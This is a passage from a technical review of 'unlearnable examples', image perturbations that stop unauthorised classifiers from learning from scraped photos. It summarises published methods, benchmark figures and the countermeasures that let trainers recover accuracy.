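Huang and colleagues computed all the perturbations with ResNet-18 and then trained four kinds of network from random weights. The table gives their accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images. The two clean columns come from separate runs.

| Network | Clean data | Sample-wise perturbations | Clean data (second run) | Class-wise perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
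| VGG-11 | 91.27% | 29.00% | 91.57% | 16.93% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.77% | 19.93% | 94.95% | 16.42% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.42% | 18.89% | 94.37% | 13.45% |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.04% | 20.25% | 95.12% | 14.71% |

Later tests with other training recipes produced similar figures. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* reports 18.47% accuracy for ResNet-18, compared with 93.40% on clean data, though the effect is weaker when the trainer freezes pretrained layers. Adversarial training removes most of the effect.

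The damage can be confined to one class. When Huang and colleagues added class-wise perturbations to only the bird pictures in CIFAR-10, the network misclassified almost all clean test birds, while the other nine classes were largely unaffected. The perturbations also don't have to be computed from the data they protect. Huang and colleagues computed class-wise perturbations on ImageNet, matched the classes by appearance (hummingbird for bird, zebra for horse), and added the perturbations to CIFAR-10. Three different networks trained on the result had about 10% accuracy, which is chance.

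The face-recognition study used the same idea to protect 50 people, with perturbations made from photographs of 100 other people in a different collection, CelebA. The model recognised the protected people in only 16% of their pictures. A user could therefore protect holiday pictures without access to the scraper's training set.

Face *verification* was much harder to prevent. A verification system decides whether two photographs show the same person by comparing the features that a network extracts from each, so it can work on people who were never in its training data. With only those 50 people protected, the system still verified them fairly well, because the network had learned good facial features from everyone else. Verification broke down only when Huang and colleagues protected the entire training set, which no individual user can arrange. The area under the ROC curve then fell from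 0.9975 to 0.5321. This is the probability that a random matching pair gets a higher similarity score than a random non-matching pair, so guessing gives 0.5.

### Why early stopping can matter

A shortcut only has to predict the label, so Huang and colleagues tested whether random noise could replace carefully computed perturbations by giving each class its own random pattern. The random patterns ruined the final model, but only after about the fifteenth pass over the data, so a trainer who stopped before then could keep a much better model. Error-minimising perturbations kept accuracy low throughout training.

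A small example shows how such a window can arise. Suppose each picture consists of two numbers, and its label is +1 for a heron or −1 for a gull. The first number is a real feature, such as the output of a rough beak detector, which is +1 or −1 and matches the label 80% of the time. The second is a faint pixel pattern, which is +0.5 or −0.5 at random in unprotected pictures. The owner sets the pattern to 0.5 times the label in every published picture.

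The scraper trains a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and predicts "heron" if the sum is positive. On unprotected data, this model would rely on the first feature alone and reach a clean accuracy of 80%.

On the protected data, both weights start at zero. The first gradient step changes each weight in proportion to the average of the feature times the label:

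first feature: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

second feature: 0.5

The weights are now in the ratio 0.6 to 0.5. On a test picture, the first feature contributes ±0.6 to the sum and the second only ±0.5 × 0.5 = ±0.25. The first feature always determines the sign of the sum, and test accuracy is 80%.

But the model still gets a fifth of the training pictures wrong, and only the second feature points to the right label on those. Further steps therefore keep adding weight to the second feature, while the weight on the first soon levels off. With a step size of 1, training goes as follows:

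| Gradient steps | Weight on real feature | Weight on shortcut | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 80% | 80% |
| 13 | 0.99 | 1.94 | 80% | 80% |
| 14 | 0.98 | 2.04 | 100% | 50% |

Once the shortcut's weight is more than twice that of the real feature, the shortcut determines the model's prediction whenever the two conflict. This first happens at step 14, when training accuracy jumps to 100% and test accuracy drops to 50%. A scraper who watches only the training accuracy will see an improvement and miss the drop. One who checks the model on clean labelled pictures will stop at step 13 and keep the 80% test accuracy. Holding back some of the protected pictures for the check would not help, because they contain the shortcut too.

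If training continues, the direction of the weights approaches the *maximum-margin solution*, which separates the two labels by the widest possible gap. To find it, look for the smallest weights w₁ and w₂ that score every training picture correctly by at least 1:

w₁ + 0.5w₂ ≥ 1 (the real feature agrees with the label)

−w₁ + 0.5w₂ ≥ 1 (the real feature disagrees)

The answer is w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2. Only the shortcut has any weight, and test accuracy is 50%.

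A stronger shortcut would make early stopping ineffective. If the owner could set the second feature to 0.8 times the label, and unprotected pictures had ±0.8 at random, the shortcut would contribute ±0.64 after the first step. That exceeds 0.6, so test accuracy would be 50% from the start. This is probably why error-minimising perturbations, which the owner has tuned to patterns that networks learn strongly and quickly, resist early stopping better than random ones.

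### Shortcuts without a surrogate network

If a shortcut only needs to be easy to learn, the owner may be able to design one directly, without computing gradients through a surrogate model. In their *SoK* review, Zhang and colleagues reserve the word "shortcut" for perturbations made this way.

Yu and colleagues built their perturbations from random numbers. For each class, they chose a different corner of a high-dimensional cube and drew random points around it, one per picture. A flat boundary can then separate any two classes, a property called *linear separability*. They turned each coordinate of a point into a uniform block of 8 by 8 pixels, assembled the blocks into an image, and scaled it down to a root-mean-square change of at most 6 on the 0–255 scale. ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with these patterns reached 13.54% accuracy, against 94.69% on clean data. Making the patterns took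 under three seconds on an ordinary processor, while error-minimising perturbations took about an hour on a graphics card.

*Autoregressive noise* hides the class in the relation between neighbouring pixels. In *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022), the owner fills the first two rows and columns of the perturbation with random values, then computes each further value as a weighted sum of the other eight in a 3-by-3 window. Each class has its own weights. Every picture gets different starting values, so no two perturbations look alike, and averaging a class reveals nothing useful.

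A shorter sequence shows why a network can still detect the pattern. With weights 0.5 and 0.5, the starting values 4 and 2 produce 3, then 2.5, then 2.75. Sliding the filter (0.5, 0.5, −1) along this sequence gives zero everywhere, whatever the starting values, whereas a sequence made with other weights generally gives nonzero results. Convolutional networks consist largely of such sliding filters. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the filters of a three-layer network by hand, and it classified the noise perfectly without any training.

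When trained with this noise on every picture, ResNet-18 reached 11.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.62% when trained on clean data. Noise made with the same ten sets of weights lowered accuracy from 83.65% to 11.65% on STL-10, which has larger pictures, so an owner can protect new photographs without having the rest of the dataset.

The pattern can be as small as one pixel. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed a single pixel in each picture, using the same position and colour throughout a class. For each class of CIFAR-10, they tried all 8,192 combinations of 1,024 positions and eight extreme colours, and kept the one with the highest ratio of average change to variance, so that the new pixel would stand out reliably. The search took about 30 seconds. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 94.01% to 15.56%, and on 100 ImageNet classes from 76.18% to 9.68%. The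 pixel's colour can change by far more than 8/255. A trainer who blanks out random squares of each picture removes the pixel often enough to reach 61.68% accuracy.

Wu and colleagues also checked what the networks had learned. They moved perturbations between classes, so that a picture of a truck might have the pixel for "frog", and counted how often a network predicted the perturbation's class. The network trained on one-pixel data did so for 72.43% of the pictures, and the one trained on error-minimising perturbations did so for 48.97%. A network trained on clean data did so at the rate expected by chance.

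*CUDA* (2023) uses blur instead of added noise. The owner blurs all pictures of one class with the same small filter and uses a different filter for each class, so a network can learn to recognise the kind of blur. Blurring that did not depend on the class lowered accuracy by only about 4 points, so the damage comes from the link between blur and label rather than from lost detail. But *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) found that CUDA's changes were at least 3.8 times the size of those in the other datasets it compared, and that classifiers trained on the blurred pictures can still generalise.

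### Perturbation-Induced Linearization

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, take a middle course. They keep a surrogate but reduce it to a linear classifier, which multiplies every pixel by a weight for each class and adds up the results. They train it on the clean pictures and then choose each perturbation δ to minimise

λ × [loss when the classifier sees δ alone, with the true label] + (1 − λ) × [distance of its prediction on (picture − δ) from an even spread over all classes]

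with λ = 0.9. The first term turns δ into a clear signal of the class. The second makes δ cancel whatever evidence a linear classifier could find in the picture itself. The owner publishes the picture minus δ, limited to 8/255 per pixel value. A network trained on the result can associate −δ with the label, and it finds less competing evidence in the rest of the picture.

ResNet-18 reached 12.77% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained on unlearnable examples, compared with 92.11% when trained on clean data. Four other networks reached between about 14% and 20%. On a 100-class ImageNet subset, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 66.00% to 2.26%. These figures are for ordinary training. Adversarial training restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to as much as 83.36%.

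Computing the CIFAR-10 perturbations took 40.53 seconds. All accuracies in the table below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The times for the one-pixel shortcut and the random blocks come from their inventors, and Liu and colleagues measured the rest.

| Method | Limit on the change | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on protected data | Time to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 8/255 per value | 94.77% | 19.93% | about 1,650 s |
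| Random blocks | 6/255 root-mean-square | 94.69% | 13.54% | under 3 s |
| Autoregressive noise | total length (L2 norm) 1 | 93.62% | 11.75% | about 15,230 s |
| One-pixel shortcut | one pixel, any colour | 94.01% | 15.56% | about 30 s |
| Class-specific blur, held to 8/255 | 8/255 per value | 91.45% | 87.45% | 9 s |
| Perturbation-Induced Linearization | 8/255 per value | 92.11% | 12.77% | 41 s |

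Two entries are surprising. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe autoregressive noise as quick to generate, but Liu and colleagues needed over four hours to generate it, perhaps because the window has to move across each picture one pixel at a time. Class-specific blur hardly works when its changes must meet the same size limit as the other methods.

### Does linear separability explain the effect?

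The success of a linear surrogate fits an explanation that Yu and colleagues proposed in 2021, that the perturbations act as shortcuts. They tested whether a linear model could predict the labels from the perturbations alone, using four earlier methods. The model fitted error-minimising perturbations, neural tangent perturbations and adversarial perturbations aimed at chosen wrong classes with 100% accuracy, and untargeted adversarial perturbations with 91.5%. On clean CIFAR-10 pictures, it managed only 49.9%.

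This changed the understanding of sample-wise perturbations. Huang and colleagues had supposed that these have no explicit correlation with the label and work only by lowering the loss on each picture, but the optimisation had evidently produced perturbations that cluster by class. Yu and colleagues concluded that all these methods work because the perturbations are linearly separable, and they used random blocks to try to prove that linear separability is enough.

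Their own control experiment qualifies that conclusion. When they used the random points directly as pixel values, without the 8-by-8 blocks, the patterns came from the same separable construction, yet the networks still reached high test accuracy. Training included random cropping and flipping, which shifts such fine patterns. A shortcut must therefore also survive any changes the trainer makes to the images.

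Perturbations can also work without being linearly separable. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, repeated the test with more methods. A linear model fitted almost all the perturbations nearly perfectly but reached only 39.58% accuracy on autoregressive noise, less than the 53.88% it reached on clean pictures. Yet autoregressive noise is among the most effective methods in the table above. It is simple for a convolutional network, which can apply the matching filters, but not for a linear model. What these perturbations share therefore seems better described as simplicity for the kind of network the trainer uses than as linear separability.

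*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) provides further evidence against the linear account. It ranked methods by separability and by how much accuracy they removed. The rank correlation was 0.03 when separability was measured on the perturbations alone and 0.28 when it was measured on the perturbed pictures, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A measure based on mutual information, which quantifies how much one variable reveals about another, had a correlation of 0.78 with the accuracy removed. The low correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because many methods have close to 100% separability and the order among them means little.

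Liu and colleagues argue for a different version of the linear account, in which the perturbations make the trained network itself behave more like a linear model. They tested this with a one-step adversarial attack, which works best on models that respond almost linearly to small changes. A network trained on half clean and half protected pictures lost 44.4 points of accuracy under a change of 1/255, while one trained on the clean half alone lost 28.0. All eight methods they tested caused an extra drop, but one of the largest, at 25 points, came from autoregressive noise, which a linear model can't classify. The extra drops may instead occur because the networks rely on faint patterns, which faint changes can disturb.

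Linear separability also makes the protection detectable. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) describes a test that any scraper can run by fitting a linear model to the downloaded pictures and checking its training accuracy. The model reaches only 46.53% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, so a much higher figure suggests planted shortcuts.

### What the networks learn besides the shortcut

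In the 2023 study, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested whether a network trained on protected pictures learns only the shortcut, as the shortcut explanation is often taken to mean. They saved the network after every pass over the CIFAR-10 data, then retrained only its last layer, which turns features into class predictions, on 5,000 clean pictures. If the network had learned nothing about real objects, its accuracy should be no better than the 35.97% achieved with an untrained network's random features.

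| Training data for the fixed layers | Best test accuracy after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 35.97% |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 34.09% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 39.56% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 47.70% |
| Autoregressive noise | 58.73% |
| Random noise, class-wise | 66.79% |
| Adversarial poisoning | 69.99% |

Networks trained on images with error-minimising perturbations learned almost nothing that retraining a layer on clean images could recover. Networks trained on data from several other methods had learned much more, even though their test accuracy before retraining was near or below chance. Retraining recovers the most accuracy with adversarial poisoning, because the retrained layer can map the mislabelled features to the correct classes.

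With autoregressive and random noise, the networks learned useful features in the first few passes over the data. Test accuracy rose early and then fell to chance as training continued, much as in the two-feature example. The figures in the table are for the best saved version of each network, so a scraper would need clean pictures both to identify that version and to retrain its last layer.

This would be a poor way to steal data, since Fowl and colleagues reached 82.30% accuracy with ordinary training on 5,000 clean pictures alone, well above anything in the table. But 69.99% from a supposedly unlearnable dataset is bad news for an owner concerned about privacy, because information about the pictures has entered the model even when the model scores poorly on the test.

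## How unauthorised trainers recover accuracy from perturbed images

Most of the low accuracies in the last two sections come from trainers who used the protected pictures unaltered. A scraper whose model gets 20% on a few clean test pictures will suspect the data and try something else. They can change the training procedure, the pictures, the starting weights or the weights of the finished model.

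### Adversarial training and the robust reply

Adversarial training replaces the ordinary loss with a worst case. For each picture, the computer first looks for the small change a that raises the loss most, and then updates the weights on the changed picture:

minimise over the weights: the average over all pictures of [ the maximum over a, within ±ρ, of the loss on (protected picture + a) ]

The trainer chooses the radius ρ. In the earlier heron and gull example, the beak feature was +1 or −1 and the planted pattern was +0.5 or −0.5. If training can shift both numbers by 0.5 in the harmful direction, it can cancel the pattern in every picture but at most halve the beak feature. Giving weight to the pattern then no longer lowers the loss, so the model has to use the beak.

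In *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Fu, He and colleagues (2022) measured how large the radius has to be by training ResNet-18 on fully protected CIFAR-10 data, with every perturbation limited to 8/255. The last two columns are for their own method, explained below.

| Training radius ρ | Clean data | Error-minimising | Wrong-class poisoning | Robust, built for 2/255 | Robust, built for 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
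| 0 (ordinary) | 94.66% | 13.20% | 22.51% | 20.60% | 27.09% |
| 1/255 | 93.74% | 22.08% | 92.16% | 22.60% | 28.21% |
| 2/255 | 92.37% | 71.43% | 90.53% | 25.41% | 30.69% |
| 3/255 | 90.90% | 87.71% | 89.55% | 46.18% | 35.80% |
| 4/255 | 89.51% | 88.62% | 88.02% | 75.14% | 48.16% |

Wrong-class poisoning fails at a radius of 1/255, an eighth of the owner's limit. Error-minimising perturbations still work at slightly larger radii on CIFAR-10, but on a 100-class ImageNet subset the smallest radius raised accuracy from 1.26% to 74.88%. The trainer loses some clean accuracy, which on that subset fell from 80.66% to 76.20% at 1/255 and to 66.62% at 4/255.

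Error-minimising perturbations depend on a low training loss, but as the radius grew, Fu and colleagues saw the loss on these pictures climb until it matched the loss on clean ones. Their reply was to minimise the loss that an adversarial trainer would see. This *robust error-minimising noise* comes from a "min-min-max" problem:

minimise over the surrogate's weights: the average over all pictures of [ the minimum over δ, within ±ε, of [ the maximum over a, within ±ρ, of the loss on (picture + δ + a) with its true label ] ]

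The innermost step simulates the adversarial trainer by searching for the change a that raises the loss most. The middle step chooses the owner's perturbation δ to keep the loss low even after this change, and the outer step trains the surrogate. The owner's limit ε must be larger than ρ, the limit on a. Otherwise a could equal −δ, which would restore the clean image, and no δ could push the loss below its value on clean data.

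For each batch of pictures, the owner's program does the following:

1. Apply several random transformations, of the kind used in data augmentation, to the perturbed pictures.
2. Find the most damaging a for each transformed version by projected gradient descent.
3. Hold those changes fixed, average the gradients over the versions, and move δ in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeat from step 1 several times.
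4. Update the surrogate on the pictures with both δ and a added.

The transformations are essential. When Fu and colleagues left them out, adversarial training at 2/255 reached 91.76% accuracy, about the same as on clean data. With the transformations, noise built for 4/255 limited ResNet-18 to 48.16% under adversarial training at that radius, though it was less effective than the original noise against ordinary training. A trainer can also recover accuracy by switching to another network. DenseNet-121, adversarially trained at 4/255 on the same protected images, reached 81.48%, compared with 83.27% on clean ones.

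### Keeping the network away from the shortcut

In the heron example, test accuracy stayed at 80% for 13 steps before the model came to rely on the shortcut. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023) saw a similar delay in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* when they trained ResNet-18 on protected CIFAR-10 pictures. Test accuracy rose for about three passes over the data and then fell sharply while training accuracy kept climbing.

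They also tested whether the early or late layers matter more. They took the first two blocks of layers from a network trained on clean data, froze them inside a new network, and trained the rest on protected images. Then they did the same with the last two blocks. The network with early layers trained on clean data scored higher on clean test images. Early layers that respond to the perturbation pass a misleading signal to all later layers, so late layers trained on clean data help little.

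Their countermeasure, *progressive staged training*, monitors how the network's final features cluster by class. Planted patterns produce compact, widely separated clusters. When the clustering passes a threshold, the program returns to the last saved weights and lowers the learning rate, beginning with the early layers. The cluster measure is meant to replace the clean labelled pictures that the scraper in the heron example needed to know when to stop. Dang and colleagues report that the method defeated all the protections they tested, though it requires repeating parts of the training. An owner might respond with a shortcut that networks learn more slowly, but that would also give the networks more time to learn what the pictures show.

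### Transforming and cleaning the pictures

Converting pictures to greyscale takes almost no computation and works surprisingly well, because many perturbations change the three colour channels differently. If a perturbation raises red and blue by 8 at some pixel and lowers green by 8, the brightness changes by only about 1.4 under the usual greyscale weights (0.299 for red, 0.587 for green and 0.114 for blue). JPEG compression weakens perturbations by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice, which is largely what the perturbations consist of.

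Augmentation distorts the pictures in many ways during training. A 2023 method called UEraser makes several heavily distorted versions of each picture, for instance by swapping colour channels, and trains on the one with the highest loss. The perturbation gives the model a shortcut that keeps the loss low, so the version with the highest loss is probably one in which the shortcut no longer works.

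*DiffUE* (Meerza, Ozturk and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protection of the same name and compares these countermeasures on CIFAR-10. Stable error-minimising noise, in the table below, is similar to robust error-minimising noise, but the owner optimises it against random changes instead of adversarial ones.

| Training pictures | Greyscale | UEraser | Diffusion purification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.65% | 92.78% | 91.17% |
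| Error-minimising | 83.23% | 90.23% | 90.33% |
| Robust error-minimising | 63.87% | 87.39% | 89.57% |
| Stable error-minimising | 34.23% | 81.56% | 89.29% |
| DiffUE | 13.99% | 14.19% | 33.97% |

Without any countermeasure, models trained on clean data reached 95.64% accuracy, and those trained on images with error-minimising perturbations reached 11.98%. UEraser therefore lowers accuracy on clean data by about 3 points and recovers nearly all the other accuracy lost to the perturbations. Robust noise, which holds up fairly well under adversarial training, gives little protection against UEraser or purification. JPEG compression alone was less effective, raising accuracy on images with error-minimising perturbations to 45.22%.

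*Searching for better distortions.* UEraser relies on three hand-picked types of augmentation, and an owner who knows them could design a perturbation that survives them. In *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (October 2026), Dang, Sura and Xiong proposed choosing automatically from up to 18 operations. They train a surrogate on the protected pictures until it depends on the shortcut, then freeze it and search for distortions that raise its loss, with penalties for changing the picture too much. At each stage, the program applies every candidate operation and takes a weighted average of the results. This makes the loss differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the operations' weights.

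Ordinary training with the distortions found in this way left test accuracy near 25%. For the first 50 of 200 training passes, the researchers therefore added UEraser's rule, which generates several distorted versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this schedule. For the first row, the search for distortions used images with error-minimising perturbations.

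| Choice of distortions | Clean | Error-minimising | Neural tangent | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 95.57% | 80.00% | 54.95% | 22.10% |
| Random choice from the same operations | 94.78% | 77.29% | 80.28% | 48.01% |
| UEraser | 91.93% | 83.88% | 90.21% | 89.36% |

The gradient search beats random choice on error-minimising perturbations, the kind it was searching against, but does much worse on the other two kinds in the table. Of three further kinds, it does better on two, including wrong-class poisoning, and worse on the third. A separate search on neural tangent pictures raised accuracy to 85.88%, which is still below UEraser. Dang and colleagues argue that a hardened perturbation would drive the search towards operations the owner had not anticipated. That is the main reason to prefer a large set of operations, but they leave the test to future work. For now,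 the older method with three augmentations is the stronger attack, although it lowers clean accuracy by a few points and needs long training.

*Purification with diffusion models.* Augmentation has to be part of every training run, whereas purification produces a cleaned dataset that the scraper can use for anything. Jiang and colleagues use a diffusion model, a generator trained to remove random noise from pictures step by step. They add enough noise to drown the perturbation and then have the model remove both. With x for the clean picture, δ for the perturbation and n for standard random noise, the noisy picture is

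√ᾱ × x + √ᾱ × δ + √(1 − ᾱ) × n

where ᾱ falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of noise steps grows. As an illustration, let pixel values run from 0 to 1 and let ᾱ be 0.99. A perturbation of 8/255 then has a size of 0.031, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, about three times as large. The picture's main shapes survive because they involve much larger differences between pixels.

Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much destroys the content. Jiang and colleagues found that several rounds of adding light noise and denoising worked better than one heavy round. They also steer the denoising to keep the result close to the protected picture, in both its pixels and the features a network extracts. This is reasonable because the owner has kept the protected picture close to the original.

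The scraper needs similar unprotected pictures to train the diffusion model, but they can be few and unlabelled, and the method still worked when they differed considerably from the protected ones. Unlabelled bird photographs would not be enough to train a species classifier, so the scraper would still be taking the species labels from the agency, along with whatever the cleaned photographs add.

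In response to all of these attacks, DiffUE moves the perturbation into the picture's content. It uses a diffusion autoencoder, which encodes a picture as 512 numbers describing its overall content and a second code for fine detail. The owner adjusts the content numbers so that a surrogate model's training loss falls to nearly zero, then decodes the result into a picture. The changes appear as slight shifts in lighting or tone. Compression and denoising preserve such features, so they also preserve the shortcut. With adversarial training at 4/255, a model trained on DiffUE images reached 17.11% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

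Meerza and colleagues also asked 56 photographers, artists and other people who post pictures online to rate how natural protected pictures looked on a five-point scale. Pictures protected with DiffUE scored 4.65 and those with robust error-minimising noise scored 2.91, compared with 4.90 for clean pictures. Participants rated the pictures with robust noise acceptable only 19.2% of the time.

DiffUE's developers ran these tests themselves, and some of their comparison figures differ greatly from earlier ones. For error-minimising noise under adversarial training at 2/255, they report 20.96% accuracy, while Fu and colleagues got 71.43%. The developers' adversarial training may have been weaker at that radius. They also did not test a purifier designed for DiffUE. Purification already recovers 33.97% accuracy, and an attacker with the same public autoencoder could try to learn what class-specific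 shifts in the content numbers look like.

### Starting from pretrained weights

A network trained from random weights has to learn both the birds and the planted pattern, and the pattern is easier to learn. A pretrained network already detects wings and beaks, so it can use these features from the first training step. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the layers of a pretrained ResNet-18 with random ones, a few at a time. Accuracy after training on protected pictures fell steadily as they replaced more layers. They also found that training on error-minimising pictures changed a pretrained network's weights about as much as training on clean pictures did, but changed the weights of a randomly initialised network very little.

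The effect is largest with *transferable unlearnable examples*, a variant of error-minimising noise intended to work across datasets and kinds of training. A ResNet-18 trained on them from random weights reaches 10.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When it starts from ImageNet weights, it reaches 82.72%, compared with 84.10% when trained on clean data. Scrapers can use pretrained weights with little effort, since anyone can download them.

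Computing the perturbations on a pretrained surrogate too hardly helped. With error-minimising noise, the trainer's accuracy fell only from 61.82% to 59.84%, and with transferable examples it was still 82.65%. Robust noise improved more, with accuracy falling from 74.46% to 56.08%. A pretrained surrogate already classifies images correctly from their real features, so there is little need for a strong pattern to minimise its loss.

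BAIT, the method that Li and colleagues propose, forces the pattern to compete with the content. Each class has one perturbation, written δᵢ for class i. The method solves

minimise over the perturbations: the average loss on (picture of class i + δⱼ) with label j, for classes i ≠ j,

where the surrogate's weights minimise the average loss on (picture of class i + δᵢ) with label i.

For the bird agency, the inner problem simulates the scraper's training on heron photographs that carry the heron pattern and the label "heron". The outer problem puts the heron pattern on photographs of gulls and adjusts it until the network classifies them as herons. The pattern therefore has to be strong enough to override what a pretrained network has learned about gulls. The agency publishes only photographs whose pattern matches the bird, with correct labels, so a network that trains on them can rely on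 the pattern instead of the bird.

BAIT looks one training step ahead to estimate how the surrogate will respond. It also makes the task harder in three stages, using first the wrong label that the network rates most plausible, then a random one, and finally the least plausible. On CIFAR-10, a pretrained ResNet-18 reached 23.68% accuracy with the first stage alone and 14.40% with all three. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 20.77% with BAIT and 55.73% with clean data.

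Every protection was tested with the same fine-tuning recipe, so the ranking is fair. The recipe reached a modest 84.10% on clean images, and a gap of 1.38 points is enough to show that transferable examples failed. BAIT's low figure is less reliable, because a recipe that learns poorly from clean images may also learn poorly from whatever BAIT leaves in protected ones. The protections were less effective against newer pretrained networks. With transferable examples, some vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, still exceeded 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. BAIT still did better than the other protections on those networks.

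Strong JPEG compression removes most of BAIT's protection. Models trained on BAIT-protected images reached only 27.48% accuracy after compression at quality 20, but 68.08% at quality 10, close to the 73.95% from clean images compressed equally hard. Quality 10 visibly damages the images, as Li and colleagues point out, but a scraper can still use them to train a classifier. An unauthorised trainer can therefore reach at least 68% accuracy, and might do better with adversarial training or diffusion purification, which Li and colleagues did not try. Like other class-wise perturbations, BAIT is also vulnerable to a single leaked original.

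### An independent comparison

Developers usually test a protection with their own training recipe. In May 2026, the *SoK* review by Zhang and colleagues compared six protections under common recipes, with ordinary augmentation such as random cropping but no special countermeasures. Two of the researchers had helped develop one of the six, provably unlearnable examples, which are designed to give certified bounds on what a trainer can learn. The networks included ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, and all started from random weights.

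| Protection | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ViT-Tiny | ImageNet subset, ResNet-18 | ImageNet subset, ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 94.50% | 77.57% | 63.42% | 37.52% |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 13.27% | 23.41% | 47.26% | 29.64% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 20.61% | 25.37% | 17.70% | 19.42% |
| Transferable | 10.07% | 35.09% | 56.16% | 31.46% |
| One-pixel shortcut (two pixels) | 32.88% | 22.93% | 56.86% | 30.14% |
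| Provably unlearnable | 10.02% | about 75% | 14.52% | 16.90% |
| Wrong-class poisoning | 9.10% | 35.13% | 6.38% | 17.80% |

Most of the protections appear almost equally effective on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, but they differ more on the 100-class ImageNet subset, where class-wise error-minimising noise leaves three-quarters of the clean accuracy and wrong-class poisoning leaves a tenth. The one-pixel shortcut held a network to 9.68% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes in its original tests, but left 56.86% in this comparison, even with two pixels. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to augmentation, since random cropping easily weakens a change of one or two pixels in a large image.

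The ranking of protections changes again when the scraper trains ViT-Tiny. Provably unlearnable examples reduce ResNet-18 to chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lower ViT-Tiny's accuracy by only two or three points. Wrong-class poisoning, the strongest protection against ResNet-18 on both datasets, is among the weaker ones against ViT-Tiny on CIFAR-10. Owners usually compute perturbations on convolutional surrogates, and a transformer may not learn the same faint patterns. However, ViT-Tiny reaches only 77.57% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, so a scraper gives up a lot of accuracy by choosing it.

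Zhang and colleagues used only a fifth of the ImageNet pictures to save computation, and they found that class-wise noise needs enough protected pictures to work well on ImageNet. Some of the 47.26% may therefore be due to the small training set. Even so, judging by the comparison, results from a single network on CIFAR-10 seem a poor guide to how a protection will perform on larger pictures.

### Nudging the finished model

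A model with 10% accuracy may still be close to a good one, in the sense that a small change to its weights would make it accurate. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a *recovery attack*. They start from the weights θ of a network trained on protected data and look for new weights θ + v that lower the loss on a tenth of the original training set, subject to

‖v‖₂ ≤ η

where the left side is the overall length of the change, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared components. After each gradient step, any v longer than η shrinks back to that length. They then measure accuracy on the test set and repeat the test with larger values of η.

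On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy rose substantially with η for all six protections, especially wrong-class poisoning. This fits the earlier finding that poisoned networks learn useful features but attach them to the wrong labels. On the ImageNet subset, the one-pixel shortcut and transferable examples seemed more resistant, but models trained on them were already fairly accurate, so there was less accuracy to recover.

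As with retraining the last layer, a scraper who has a clean tenth of the data may do just as well by training on that alone. The test is more useful to owners who care about privacy, because it shows how much a model with low accuracy may still have learned. One response is provably unlearnable examples, which use perturbations chosen to keep accuracy low for all nearby weights as well.

### When only part of the data is protected

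All the attacks above assume that every training picture carries a perturbation. A scraper who collects bird photographs from many websites will have clean ones too, and even a small share of clean pictures greatly raises accuracy. A pretrained ResNet-18 reached 14.40% accuracy when BAIT was applied to all of CIFAR-10, and 71.88% when it was applied to 90% of the pictures.

But training on the clean tenth alone gave 67.57% accuracy, so the protected pictures added only about 4 percentage points. The table shows the same comparison for CIFAR-10 with four-fifths of the pictures protected. Its last column gives the share of the possible gain that the protection prevented. The robust noise is the version built for 4/255.

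| Protection and training | Clean fifth alone | Mixture | Everything clean | Gain prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising, adversarial training at 2/255 | 83.37% | 91.14% | 92.37% | 14% |
| Robust error-minimising, same training | 83.37% | 82.98% | 92.37% | all |
| Robust error-minimising, adversarial training at 4/255 | 79.41% | 88.09% | 89.51% | 14% |
| Error-minimising, pretrained network | 73.88% | 80.52% | 84.10% | 35% |
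| Transferable, pretrained network | 73.88% | 83.03% | 84.10% | 10% |
| BAIT, pretrained network | 73.88% | 74.95% | 84.10% | 90% |

The first three rows use figures from Fu and colleagues, and the rest use figures from Li and colleagues. In ordinary training from random weights, error-minimising noise prevented about three-quarters of the gain. Adversarial training or a pretrained start reduces that share to between a seventh and a third. Robust noise makes the protected pictures worthless to a trainer who uses a radius of 2/255, but a trainer who doubles the radius gets most of their value back. The larger radius also produces a more accurate model, at 88.09% compared with 82.98%.

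BAIT prevents most of the gain in this test, but Li and colleagues did not combine the mixture with heavy compression, which had undone BAIT when every picture was protected. Owners of only a small part of a scraper's collection cannot bring the model's accuracy close to chance, however strong the perturbation. They can at most make their own pictures useless to the scraper.

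## What can be guaranteed about unlearnability

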